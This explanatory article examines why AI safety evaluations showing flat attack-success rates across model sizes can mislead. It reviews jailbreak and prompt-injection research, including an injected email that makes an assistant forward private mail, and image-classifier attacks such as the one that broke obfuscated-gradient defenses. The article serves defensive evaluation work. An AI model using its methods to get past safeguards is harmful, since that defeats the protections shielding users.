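# Why AI defenses that look stable across model sizes can fail against a new attacker

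## What does a flat line on a safety chart show?

The adversarial robustness of a language model is its ability to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it misbehave. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to written input, called the prompt. Such models run chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which can also read a user's email, browse the web and operate other software. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Many also add outside protections, such as a filter that screens the input or a second model that checks the output. Any such measure, inside the model or around it, is called a defense. Researchers test a defense by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed.

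Developers also tend to release models in families, with much the same design at several sizes. Size is the number of parameters, the values set during training, and ranges from about half a billion (0.5B) to many hundreds of billions. Researchers can plot a family's results as a scaling curve, with model size along the bottom and the share of successful attacks up the side. Sometimes the points form a flat line, and a reader may conclude that size makes no difference to safety. If the line is just above zero, the reader may instead conclude that the defense works and will keep working as models grow.

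A flat line on a safety chart doesn't show how a defense will perform against a new attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses, changing only the attacker. Most of the defenses had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks got through most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

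A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user who types that input.

In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the user's wishes. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work on Google's Gemini, describe how this could happen to the model in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. A user regularly asks the assistant to summarize unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing instructions. The assistant reads them when it fetches the new mail and, if the attack works, forwards the user's private emails to the attacker.

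Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against prompt injections, because the injected request can be an ordinary one, such as forwarding an email. The model has to recognize that the request came from the wrong person. A low success rate for jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence that the same model resists prompt injections.

### What the percentage counts

The vertical axis shows the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal according to a stated judge. A test case is normally a goal, such as one harmful request from a fixed list, rather than a single try at it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this leaves much unspecified, including how many tries each goal gets. One research team they discuss reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one against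 the same model. The team generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and scored the most promising one. It generated only one response per request with the older method, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack has succeeded. The simplest kind is a program that looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. Stricter judges check whether the response answers the request. The choice of judge can almost entirely determine the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models. One of the attacks translated each request into a language that is rare in training data. Its ASR was 96.0% when judged by the refusal-phrase program and 2.7% when judged by a language model with detailed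 scoring instructions. The researchers read 50 responses selected from one of the three models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes can bend a curve. Write α for the true share of successes, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then the ASR that an evaluator should expect to see is

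ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have an actual attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Such errors can just as easily hide a real difference. This matters for charts of model size because judges are not equally reliable across sizes. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, tested 12 models from 0.5B to 671B parameters and found that the judge agreed least with a human checker on the models with the highest ASR, which were mostly the small ones.

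*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a defense contains the evaluator's own judge and blocks every output the judge flags. This defense would score 0% by construction on a model of any size, even if it let through harmful outputs that the judge fails to recognize.

### What the evaluation holds fixed

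Every attack success rate (ASR) is measured under a threat regime, which is the set of conditions on the attacker that an evaluation holds fixed. These conditions are the attacker's access, knowledge, method and budget.

Access is what the attacker can see of the model. White-box attackers see its weights (parameters) and its gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box attackers see only the outputs, sometimes with scores, which are the probabilities the model gave them. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access, while a customer using a company's website usually sees only text.

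What the attacker knows about the defense and its surroundings determines whether an attack can be adaptive, meaning designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. A static attack comes from a fixed list or an earlier paper and does not change in response to the defense. For prompt injections, the attacker's knowledge of the victim also matters. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who may know what the user tends to ask but does not know the private data in advance.

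Method is the way the attacker looks for an input that works, and most methods belong to one of four families:

- Gradient search uses white-box access to adjust an input step by step so that the forbidden output becomes more likely.
- In automated search by another model, a second language model proposes attacks, receives the target's reactions and revises its proposals.
- Repeated sampling relies on the randomness in a model's replies and sends the same request, or slight variations of it, many times over.
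- Human red-teaming leaves the search to people, who bring ingenuity and a sense of what the model might fall for.

None of the four methods makes the others redundant. Repeated sampling is worth running, even though it sounds crude. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to one older model, repeating each one unaltered 100 times, and for half of them got responses that their stricter judge counted as successes. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people working by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did. There is also no agreed boundary to the space that all these methods search, since any text might be an attack.

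Budget is the limit on what the attacker may use, measured in attempts, queries, optimization steps, computing operations or expert hours. Researchers disagree about how to treat it. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluator should give the attacker plenty of computing power, because the aim is to learn whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in a day. Shi and colleagues put more weight on the resources an attack requires. They note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so in most cases a defense improves security by making an attack harder and more expensive. On either view, an ASR without a stated budget is close to meaningless, because readers can't tell how much effort the attacks took or whether the test included a well-resourced attacker.

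All of this fits into one expression:

ASR = f(s, A, B)

Here s is the size of the model, A is the threat regime and B is the budget. Strictly speaking the budget is part of the regime, but it is the part that an attacker can most easily increase, so it gets a letter of its own and A covers the rest. For any one regime, f is a surface. Size runs along one horizontal direction, budget along the other, and the height is the ASR. Another regime has another surface. (The judge and the list of requests matter as well. Chouldechova and colleagues build both into their definition of a threat model, and here it is enough to assume that they stay the same throughout.)

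An evaluator who tests ten model sizes with one attack at one budget has measured f(s, A₀, B₀), where only the size s varies. A flat line shows that f stays constant across those sizes for that attack and budget. As the budget grows, f may still rise steeply, and may rise at different rates for different sizes. It may also behave very differently under another attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier work on these grounds, arguing that experiments that fix the compute and try a handful of sizes support only limited conclusions, since more compute on either side could change the result drastically.

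### How a fixed attacker flattens the curve

The simplest cause of a flat line is an attack too weak to break anything. An ASR cannot fall below 0%, so when an attack almost never works, the models can differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, which is too little for ordinary test sets to detect. Suppose one model has a true rate of 0.25%, another has twice that, and the evaluator tries 400 requests on each, the number Pal used. On average, the attack will succeed once on the first model and twice on the second. But it will fail on every request more than a third of the time for the first model and about one time in seven for the second. Static attacks tend to become this weak as they age, because a list of published jailbreaks records what worked on earlier models, and developers can train on such lists. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break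 on Different Jailbreaks*, had to discard some benchmark prompts because the public safety data they used to train their models already contained them.

At the other end, an attack can be so strong that it succeeds against every model. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a white-box attack on 40 open models between 0.5B and 32B parameters, with no limit on the number of rounds, and reached 100% ASR on every one. A chart of those results would be a flat line, even though some models took far more rounds to break than others. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the mean number of rounds rose from 1.95 for the smallest model to 55.61 for the largest, a factor of 28. A chart of rounds would show this difference, but a chart of ASR does not. Howe and colleagues avoided both extremes by choosing a different attack strength for each task, so that success rates would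 not cluster at 0% or 100%.

A less visible problem is that the attack may have been tuned on a different model from the one being tested. Researchers often do this because they lack access to the target's weights or because tuning a new attack for each model takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues found that the best attack can differ even between near-identical models. They gave the same safety training to 150 models of 1B parameters from 75 runs of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text). Some of the runs used the same data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order in which it reads the data. They then found which of 91 attack templates worked best on each model. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of the later training, the same template worked best on both in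 67% of pairs. When the models were pretrained on the same data with different seeds, that fell to 27%.

A team might tune an attack on the smallest model in a family and then reuse it on the larger ones, which it fits less well. If the larger models are easier to break, the poorer fit can offset that difference and make the line flat. The size of this effect is uncertain. In Chang and colleagues' data, the prompts that most often broke one model broke a sibling trained from another seed only about 7% less often, which would not flatten the line much. But those siblings had the same size and the same safety data, and an attack would presumably lose more between a 1B model and a 70B one.

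Some defenses disrupt an attacker's search without fixing the weakness it is meant to find. Automated attacks change the input slightly, measure whether the target has come closer to complying, and keep the change if it has. A defense that makes this measurement useless disrupts the search as much on a large model as on a small one, so the evaluator records near-zero results at every size. Inputs that break the models still exist, and an attacker who searches differently may find them. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text gives a similar result in a different way. Xiu and colleagues tested such a filter with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Three older gradient attacks scored between 15% and 42% without the filter and 0% with it, but the newer attack scored 87% with it. An evaluator with only the three older attacks would have reported that the defense worked completely, quite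 likely at every model size, since the filter screens the text before the model receives it.

A model may also appear secure because it is too weak to carry out an attack. To leak a user's data, it has to understand the attacker's instructions, pick out the right information and send it to the right place. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test that used prompt injection to try to make models email a user's (invented) passport number to an attacker. One of the attacks succeeded in 64.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and in 98.4% against the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google attributed the lower figure to the smaller model's lower capability rather than to greater resilience.

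A safety chart can look flat because small models' incompetence hides a real difference in safety. A small model might fail to help the attacker 90% of the time because it cannot do the task, and a large one might fail equally often because its safety training is good. The chart would show a 10% attack success rate for both. The line is unlikely to stay flat, since the next small model will be more capable. Evaluators can partly separate the two causes. Howe and colleagues score a model only on the cases it handled correctly before the attack. Pal separately counts replies that are neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. Under jailbreak, these made up 31.1% of the replies from a 0.5B model and 0.6% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a single percentage for "attack failed" would have combined unclear replies with refusals.

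Averaging over attacks can also produce a flat line from two sloping ones. The tests in *Gemini 2.5* include two attacks in which another model writes and revises the injection. One uses the target's probability scores and succeeded 40.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 61.4% against the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other sees only text and succeeded 53.6% of the time against Flash and 30.8% against Pro. An evaluator who ran just these two and published the mean would report a nearly flat line, with 47.2% for Flash and 46.1% for Pro. Google also ran a third attack, which adds random fragments of text and keeps those that help. It succeeded 4.2% of the time against Flash and 63.8% against Pro, and including it changes the means to 32.9% and 52.0%. In this case, whether the averaged line slopes depends on which attacks the evaluator chooses to include.

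### A worked example

A small invented example shows how much a single slice can hide. It uses log-odds, which spread out the values that percentages bunch together near 0% and 100%. If p is the probability that an attack succeeds, the log-odds (or logit) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 0.25% has about −6, and 99.75% has about +6. Real data often look simpler on this scale. In Pal's experiment, wrapping the same requests in published jailbreaks raised the ASR by 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points depending on the model, but it raised the log-odds by between 1.7 and 2.9 for all 12 models.

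Suppose, then, that for some attack the log-odds of breaking a model are

−6 + k · log₁₀(C),

where C is the compute that the attacker spends, with the cheapest test set at C = 1. The number k measures how well extra compute pays. Each tenfold increase in C adds k to the log-odds. Let k be 2 for a small model and 1 for a large one. At C = 1 the logarithm is zero, k drops out, and both models sit at −6. At C = 1,000 the logarithm is 3, which puts the small model at −6 + 6 = 0 and the large one at −6 + 3 = −3. Converted back to percentages, and carried further:

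| Attack compute C | ASR, small model (k = 2) | ASR, large model (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.67% |
| 100 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 11.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.75% | 50% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.75% |

Each row shows results at a fixed budget and could be plotted as its own chart. The top row is a flat line near zero. The row for C = 1,000 shows a large benefit from size, and at C = 10,000 the gap widens to 76 points. The bottom row is flat again, at the ceiling. Three evaluators using different budgets could therefore report no effect of size, a large effect and no effect for the same two models, all with correct measurements. In this example, the larger model only delays the attacker. It also reaches 50%, but at a budget a thousand times what the small model required.

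If both models instead have k = 2, the two columns become identical, and the line across sizes is flat at every budget. But the whole line rises with the budget, from 0.25% at C = 1 to 50% at C = 1,000. Size makes no difference here, and the defense is failing on both models.

At C = 1 the two worlds produce the same chart. A reader who infers from it that size does not matter is wrong in the first world and right in the second. A reader who infers that the defense works is wrong in both if a real attacker can reach C = 1,000. Correcting these two mistakes takes different evidence. To find out whether size matters, a team has to compare the curves for several sizes at several budgets. To find out whether the defense works, it has to measure the height of the curve at the budget a real attacker would have, and testing one model can be enough to show that the defense fails. If a team tests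 ten sizes at ten budgets and finds the same rising curve for every size, it has good evidence that size is irrelevant to this attack and that the defense gets weaker as the attacker's budget grows.

Even a complete table of this kind covers only one attack. Suppose somebody finds a better attack, for which the large model's log-odds start at −2 instead of −6 and k is still 1. Its ASR is 11.9% at C = 1 and 73% at C = 1,000, where the old attack reached 4.7%. No amount of testing with the old attack would have predicted this, because the new attack has its own surface.

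## What did a decade of work on image classifiers teach about robustness claims?

Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers years before anyone was attacking chatbots. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "ship". In 2013 researchers showed they could make one misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many groups proposed defenses over the following years, and other groups broke most of them.

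Image classifiers should be the easier case, because every test image comes with a correct label, so evaluators can count successes without a fallible judge, and they can state exactly what the attacker may do. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 10,000 small test images in ten classes, the usual perturbation limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Evaluators then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Unlike with an attack success rate, a higher number is better for the defender. In principle robust accuracy covers every change within the limit, but nobody can check them all. A test therefore gives only an upper bound, since the reported accuracy is too high if the attack misses a change that would have worked.

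The standard way to look for such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs white-box access and a loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct answer. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the current image, y is its correct label, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The attacker moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then moves any value past the limit back to the limit. After tens or hundreds of steps, an undefended classifier usually mislabels the image.

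PGD is also the basis of adversarial training, the most durable defense. Developers run the attack on the training images and train the model to label the results correctly.

### Defenses that spoil the gradient

A defense can disrupt PGD's search by making the gradient useless, as described earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for this effect in nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on the effect, which the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on the attacker set in each defense's original paper.

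Some of these defenses shatter the gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so the classifier's input changes in jumps. Between jumps the slope is zero, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended classifier normally to get its output, but when they computed the gradient they replaced the encoding with a smooth function of similar shape. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

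Other defenses add randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attackers used the average gradient over many draws. The paper proposing the defense had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally "impossible".

In a third group of defenses, the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes through a very long computation. PixelDefend, for example, uses a second network to clean up the image piece by piece before the classifier receives it. An approximate gradient was again enough to break it. Defense-GAN, which works on a similar idea, partly withstood attack. Athalye and colleagues could construct adversarial images that a perfect version of its cleaning step would leave unchanged, but the actual step disturbed them, and the best practical attack succeeded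 45% of the time.

| Defense | Robust accuracy its authors reported | Under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Image transformations (strongest version) | over 60% | 0% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy at the same limit, so adding the encoding, as in the second row, made the model easier to break. This is probably because the encoding also weakened the attack used during training, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks.

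Adversarial training itself held up. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the best-known version on CIFAR-10, much lower than 80%, but they could not refute the claims made for it.

They also listed symptoms of a broken attack. One is a success rate that stays flat as evaluators raise the perturbation limit. Attacks should succeed more often as the limit rises, and should always succeed with no limit, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture. A flat curve is therefore evidence against the attack and only weak evidence about the defense. Another symptom is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker knows strictly more. The thermometer paper had this symptom in its own data. Adversarial examples copied from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%.

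### Adaptive attacks that weren't adaptive enough

The field responded by demanding that defenses be tested with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested with such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defenses from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and got around all 13. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model without the defense.

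Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original evaluations. A common mistake in those evaluations had been to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense without asking how the new defense differed. One of the 13 defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the output change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Its designers meant it to destroy gradient information, although the 2018 paper had explained two years earlier why that doesn't work.

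Several evaluations had another flaw that more compute might not fix. Their attacks maximized a loss, but a high loss did not reliably mean a wrong answer, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could miss the images that fool the classifier. The attack's success rate would then level off as its compute budget grew, and the evaluator could easily take the plateau as a measure of the defense's strength.

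Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defenses. But a month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks that anyone can run without tuning.

Croce and Hein began with the flaws in plain PGD. Its step size is fixed, and if that size is poorly chosen, the search stalls after a few steps and running it longer doesn't help. Its usual loss also goes flat when the classifier is extremely confident. They demonstrated this by dividing all of one classifier's scores by a constant. This didn't change any of the classifier's decisions, but PGD found far more adversarial examples because the gradients no longer rounded to zero.

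AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third is another white-box method, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries. The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they got lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

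I think both conclusions are right, but about different things. Running a fixed suite of attacks is an easy way to catch careless evaluations, but catching a defense that the suite's designers didn't foresee requires a tailored attack. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, but it became the basis of RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, and so the attack behind most of the numbers that researchers compare.

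### Scaling laws measured with one attack

With a common yardstick in place, researchers could ask whether larger models and more training compute would solve the problem. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying their size, the training loss, the strength of the training attack and the use of synthetic images. They split the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each and fitted

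accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

where FLOPs counts the arithmetic operations used in training. An exponent this small means a nearly flat curve. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would take a model from 60% to roughly 61.4%. The exponent is rounded to a single digit, so the gain could be half that or half as much again, and nobody should extrapolate the formula very far.

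A more awkward problem with the fit is that small details of training, which Debenedetti and colleagues could not identify, mattered more than the whole hundredfold range of compute they tested. They rebuilt one earlier team's training set-up as closely as they could and got 59.92%, where that team had reported 63.58%. With an exponent of 0.01, making up that difference would take several hundred times the compute. They worked with one small dataset and give no confidence intervals. The result is decent evidence that compute alone improves robustness little with these recipes, and weaker evidence about better ones.

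Better recipes did help. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the quality of those images, which came from image generators. For hypothetical synthetic images of perfect quality, their main fit is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. The 0.48 stays whatever anyone spends. To turn loss into accuracy they fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, and at L = 0.48 this gives 0.898. Hence the predicted ceiling of about 90%.

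The formula also predicts that a model would approach it slowly. With 300 million parameters and 100 million perfect images, L is about 0.68 and the predicted accuracy is 74%. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times the compute and raises the prediction to 81%. Another hundredfold increase in compute raises it to about 85%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They also used the fits to train more efficiently, and their best model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record.

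To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled their best model. They estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label, such as "horse", no longer fitted what people saw. Without the invalid images, the model's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

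So part of the apparent limit on robustness comes from the test's rules, which count some unanswerable images as failures. But the close match between the two figures of 90% shouldn't be given much weight, because three colleagues are a small sample and the curve extends far beyond the data. A second formula that the team fitted leaves a loss of 0.52 at the end, which the same straight line converts to about 87%.

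Both studies measured robustness against essentially one attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which takes much less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give accuracies about 1% higher. Both studies used only attacks that make small changes to every colour value. In the notation of the previous section, these are careful measurements of f(s, A₀, B₀), with training data and compute varying alongside size. They don't measure robustness to an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. Athalye and colleagues had already noted that training against one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against others.

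### The same models under other attackers

What happens to the effect of size when the attacker changes? Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, took adversarially trained models from RobustBench and ran black-box attacks on them. They used ImageNet, a benchmark of larger and more varied photographs, with a limit of 4/255. Two of the architectures came in two sizes with the same kind of defense: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. The B versions have about 88 million parameters and the L versions about 197 million. These are the attack success rates for AutoAttack and four of the 14 black-box attacks:

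| Attack | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 28.01% | 25.95% | 27.14% | 25.98% |
| Square | 8.90% | 8.56% | 8.71% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | 1.63% | 1.42% | 1.28% | 1.65% |
| BASES | 1.38% | 1.16% | 0.96% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 1.34% | 1.47% | 1.14% | 1.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the larger model was slightly harder to fool in both the ConvNeXt and Swin families. Under black-box attacks, the effect of size depended on the family. The larger ConvNeXt was harder to fool than the smaller one for 11 of the 14 attacks, but the larger Swin was easier to fool for 13. Size also changed which family did better. The smaller Swin did better than the smaller ConvNeXt against all 14 attacks, but the larger Swin did worse than the larger ConvNeXt against ten of them.

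These reversals are a poor basis for a theory because the attacks are too weak to distinguish the models. Most of the rates are below 2%, and a difference of 0.2 points is about ten of the 5,000 test images.

Djilani and colleagues then strengthened some of the attacks. BASES, like many black-box attacks, relies on surrogates, which are models the attacker owns and can study. The attacker finds changes that fool the surrogates and hopes they will also fool the target. All the surrogates in the table were ordinary models without defenses. When Djilani and colleagues included adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55% for BASES and from 0.53% to 8.16% for another attack, GHOST. When BASES attacked an undefended target, using these surrogates lowered its success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. The near-zero results had depended on a poor match between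 the surrogates and the target, and anyone can download better-matched surrogates from the leaderboard.

Adversarial training still appears to work. Even the improved black-box attacks did less damage than AutoAttack, as one would expect if the training made models more robust rather than just obscuring their gradients. But a model's leaderboard rank doesn't reliably predict how well it resists other attacks. A model that combined a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second against AutoAttack but did worse against several black-box attacks than much older models with plain adversarial training.

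### Two re-evaluations from 2026

Designers can also build a defense that evades a standard attack suite, deliberately or not. Some recent defenses add a dummy class for every real class, so a ten-class model has twenty outputs. Training steers attacked pictures of cats toward "dummy cat", and when the model is used, the system translates "dummy cat" back into "cat".

AutoAttack is designed to push the score for "cat" below another score. The dummy's score is usually the easiest to raise, but the defense still answers "cat" when the dummy scores highest. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that lowers the scores of the real class and its dummy together. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of one leading defense of this type fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under DAWA. Two related defenses fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18%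 to 39.83%.

AutoAttack ran for 4,900 steps here, and the new attack overtook it after three, so the number of steps had little to do with the difference. An evaluator who doubted the original figure and ran AutoAttack for ten times as many steps would probably still have accepted it, because the extra steps would have optimized the wrong objective.

The other case concerns privacy. In a model-inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct recognizable faces of the people in its training data. An earlier study of three defenses had found that models that resisted adversarial examples better also leaked more, plausibly because robust models rely more on features that people can see, which a recognizable reconstruction needs. Several newer defenses seemed to avoid this tradeoff, because they leaked little without giving up the corresponding robustness.

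Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, suspected that some defenses had scored well because the attack was not adapted to them. Evaluators had been running it with its published settings, even on defenses that alter the gradients it follows. Smith and colleagues replaced its loss and multiplied its learning rate (the size of its steps) by ten. On FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity faces, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defense called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another, Trap-MID. The old attack had scored 82.3% on a model with no defense.

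Most of the apparent exemption went away, though the attack was not the only cause. Smith and colleagues fitted the tradeoff on the original defenses and used it to predict leakage for the others. The fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, improved from 0.598 to 0.655 with the adapted attack. It reached 0.740 when they also used an adversarially trained classifier to judge whether a reconstructed face was the right one. For one adversarially trained model, changing only the judge raised the share of reconstructions recognized from 43.0% to 90.1% on the same images.

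The defenses still have some value. On FaceScrub, the adapted attack also did better against the undefended model, reaching 96.9%, so NegLS still gave some protection at 69.2%. On a second dataset, CelebA, the adapted attack raised leakage under NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The old evaluation had greatly exaggerated the benefit of NegLS on FaceScrub but hardly at all on CelebA, and no one could have distinguished the two cases using the original numbers.

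## Are larger language models harder to attack?

It depends on the attack. Within a family of language models, one attack may work less often as the models grow while another works more often. Researchers have compared model sizes since 2022, and their results seem to contradict each other because the teams ran different attacks.

### From three sizes to 33 models

The first large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), came from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic paid people to try to draw harmful replies out of models in conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. The models came in three sizes, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, with four versions of each. The version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the replies that people prefer, became harder to attack as it grew. The trend was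 flat for the other three versions: a plain language model; the same model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless; and a system that generated several replies and kept the least harmful.

So even in the first study, size helped only with a particular kind of training. Three sizes are also too few to tell a steady trend from a single jump.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) made a much broader comparison, of 18 attack methods on 33 models, 24 of them open. The methods included gradient search, attacks that another model writes and revises, human-written jailbreaks, and the undisguised request. The benchmark contains 510 harmful requests, of which 100 are for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material such as a description of a person, and 110 include an image.

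For most requests, the judge was a 13B language model that the team had trained for the purpose. It counted an attack as successful if the target clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if it did it badly, so buggy malicious code still counted. Without this rule, a small model could seem safe just because it wasn't capable enough to do the task well. For the copyright requests, a program checked whether the output contained the protected text.

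The team then compared sizes within six model families, from 7B to 70B parameters, under four of the attack methods. They found no correlation between size and robustness, while attack success rates differed widely between families. Copyright requests were an exception, because they succeeded more often on the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

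*HarmBench* reports that robustness is independent of model size. But it also found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. If the ranking of models changes so much with the attack, a flat trend across model sizes under four attacks is a poor guide to whether the trend will be flat under a fifth.

### What can seven models establish?

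Niloy and Rahaman (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, which tested seven open models with 3B to 14B parameters. They sent each model the same 250 prompts, 50 for each of five types of jailbreak, and took one reply per prompt. A language model labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Harmful and partly harmful replies counted as successful attacks.

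Niloy and Rahaman compared model size with attack success rate (ASR) using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to +1. The correlation was −0.64, so the larger models tended to be harder to attack. But the p-value was 0.12, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight. They concluded that size does not predict robustness.

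Seven models are too few to support that conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval around −0.64 runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong benefit of size to a slight disadvantage. With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.64, a seven-model study would fail to detect it about two times in three, and it would take around 17 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Sending more prompts would make each model's ASR more precise, but it wouldn't solve this problem because there would still be only seven models.

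Seven models are enough to refute the rule that larger models are always harder to attack, because one clear counterexample is sufficient. The 3B model had an ASR of 30.8%, while one of the 7B models had an ASR of 62.0%. The two 7B models were also 33 points apart, which size can't explain.

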